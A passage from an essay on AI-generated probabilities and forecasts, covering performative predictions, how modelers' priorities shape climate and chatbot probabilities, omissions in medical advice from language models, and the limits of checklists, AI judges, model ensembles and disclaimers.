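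The models did better on a causal question about vaccination in a simulated epidemic. All 23 with complete answers beat a forecast that left out the vaccine. That forecast was easy to beat, since the vaccine cut the risk of infection per exposure by 95% and up to 90% of the population received it. Without vaccination, only seven of the 24 models beat simple textbook equations for epidemics.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

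Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and does not find it reassuring that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make them. Even an honest forecast can change events. Suppose officials will act against an outbreak only if its forecast probability is above 50%, and the chance of an outbreak is 20% if they act and 80% if they don't. Then no forecast they read can be accurate. Any forecast above 50% leads them to act and turns out too high, while any forecast of 50% or less leads them not to act and turns out too low.

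A forecaster can avoid this by reporting both numbers, 20% with action and 80% without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts like these as a solution. Both numbers stay correct whatever the officials decide, provided the forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision. Conditional forecasts are therefore useful for choosing a policy and for keeping a published forecast accurate, but they are the kind on which AI has the weaker record.

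Harford's other concern is that people benefit from making forecasts themselves. Scenario planning brings experts and decision makers together to think through what might happen, and taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. People who only read an AI's number miss these benefits, and they may also overlook an outcome that nobody had thought to ask about. An organization could keep much of the benefit by having its staff list possible outcomes and make their own forecasts before they consult an AI.

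### How past priorities shape a probability

Choices that modelers made years ago can affect a probability even if the user now specifies exactly what to estimate. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made this argument about climate models in 2009. *why values and science* (2016) explains it with an example in which scientists add surface ice to a model first and ocean currents later. They need makeshift fixes to get the ice part working, and then they build the ocean part around those fixes. If they had started with ocean currents, they would have ended up with a different model, with different predictions and estimates of uncertainty. If they started with ice because it seemed more pressing, that judgment still affects the model's probabilities, whether or not anyone agrees with it today. Nobody can check how large that effect is, because rebuilding such a model in every possible order would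 take far too long.

Parker (2014), in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, replies that the argument exaggerates the role of values. Scientists may start with ice because they already have the code, they know more about ice, or a leading group did the same. The correction is fair, but it doesn't help the person who has to use the probability, because the probability still depends on choices that the evidence didn't require.

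*Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) extends the argument to other fields that rely on simplified models. Ideally, scientists would judge new evidence in light of everything they know, but nobody can do that calculation for something as complex as the weather, so they use a model in place of much of their knowledge. Modelers accept simplifications that do little damage to the predictions they care about most. With other priorities, they would have simplified other things, and the same knowledge and evidence would have produced a different probability. Unlike Rudner's argument, which was about which errors are worse, this one is about which quantities deserve the most accuracy.

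Because of these priorities, forecasts may be less accurate for places that matter less to the modelers. Parker and Winsberg give the example of African countries that depend on global forecasts from Europe and North America. The priorities needn't push a probability in a direction that anyone wants. For example, a German weather service doesn't make rain in Hamburg seem more or less likely by working hardest on rainfall in Germany. A simplification can also remove a number. If a model of an ecosystem lumps several species together, it can't show what a policy would do to any one of them, and people who depend on one of those species for food won't learn that they have a reason to object.

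Scientists might try to correct for such influences, but in a model that many people have built over decades, nobody knows what all the simplifications do. Rounding the results helps somewhat. For one path of future emissions, all the model projections exceeded 2°C of warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called that outcome "likely", its word for anything above 66%. Parker and Winsberg think the panel would probably have used the same word if only 96% of the projections had exceeded 2°C. Rounding this way keeps small differences between models from affecting the report, but it makes the report less precise.

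*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal of value-free probabilities is achievable when the choice of methods adds little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate them. Tomorrow's chance of rain from a good weather service may come close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot's answer to a stranger's open-ended question probably doesn't. The chatbot's developer also set priorities by choosing the training data and the tests. A model that does well on American medical exams may give worse probabilities for crop diseases in Malawi, and a farmer there couldn't tell this from the number.

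### Asking for more and fixing the questions in advance

The simplest way for users to fix an omission is to ask about it. A chatbot will discuss side effects, longer time periods and alternatives for as long as the user likes, which is an advantage over a printed leaflet or a busy doctor. But a patient who has heard only about cure rates has little reason to ask about lasting pain.

Professionals may not ask much either. Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write treatment plans, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians who used it averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages per case, and those who wrote more messages didn't produce better plans. Using the AI improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions it made.

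Asking for more probabilities can also produce inaccurate ones. Lee and colleagues asked models about rare events in a city simulator. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation is expected because the researchers selected events with a true probability of 5% or less, which leaves much more room to guess too high than too low. But errors of this size could change decisions. Suppose the treatment described earlier carried no risk of pain but a 1.5% risk of something five times as bad as missing the cure. The expected loss would be 0.075, well below the treatment's advantage of 0.20. If an AI reported the risk as 5%, the patient would calculate an expected loss of 0.25 and wrongly decline.

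Another remedy is to fix the questions beforehand. For each common operation, a hospital or a medical society could list the outcomes, time periods and alternatives that matter to patients, and require the AI to give a probability for each or state that it has none. Whoever writes the list would still make value judgments, but openly, and patients' groups could ask for changes. The *JANUS* results give some reason to expect models to cover a short list reliably. Lists suit decisions that many people face, such as whether to have a knee replacement, better than a new policy whose side effects nobody has thought of yet.

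A general instruction to be thorough is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues found that prompts encouraging complete recommendations improved general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse. Using a second model to check the advice for omissions doesn't work well either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge detected wrong statements in clinical text fairly well (AUROC 0.81) but was little better than chance at detecting omissions (0.58). When the only faults were wrong statements, telling the judge to also check for completeness raised its false alarm rate from 53% to 73% without making it better at separating faulty texts from correct ones.

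### Comparing models and disclosing omissions

Users can also ask several models the same question. This helps if the models leave out different things, and Wu and colleagues found that combining several AI agents improved the advice of general-purpose models. But agreement between models is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, call a set of climate models "a collection of best guesses", because each group tries to build the most accurate model it can and nobody designs the set to cover the full range of uncertainty. Parker and Winsberg add that models may agree because their builders had similar priorities and made the same simplifications. Language models share much of their training data, and the cancer study found more omissions than errors in nearly all the models it tested. If five chatbots all report a 90%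 cure rate and none mentions lasting pain, the patient may become more confident in the wrong decision.

The remaining option is to tell users that something may be missing. Chatbots already do this in a general way by recommending that users consult a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which covered 41 models and 35,055 answers about mental health, the models did so in 95% of their answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of those to clinicians. This is sensible advice, and a professional may well fill the gap, but patients can't tell from it what the answer left out.

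More detailed warnings have mixed effects. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people looked at sample conversations about health. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others first read cards describing the risks of language models, some of which also explained why the risks arise. The cards lowered trust by about half a standard deviation, and health-specific cards lowered it more. Overall, they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Compared with the disclaimer alone, they raised confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among people who enjoy analytical thinking less. The study didn't test whether people made good decisions about relying on AI, and people who become less sure when to trust a chatbot may have good reason to be.

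These cards described what can go wrong with language models in general. A note such as "these figures don't include the risk of lasting pain" would be more useful to the patient in the example, who could then ask about that risk before deciding. But an AI can add such a note only if it, or its developer, has noticed that the risk is missing.
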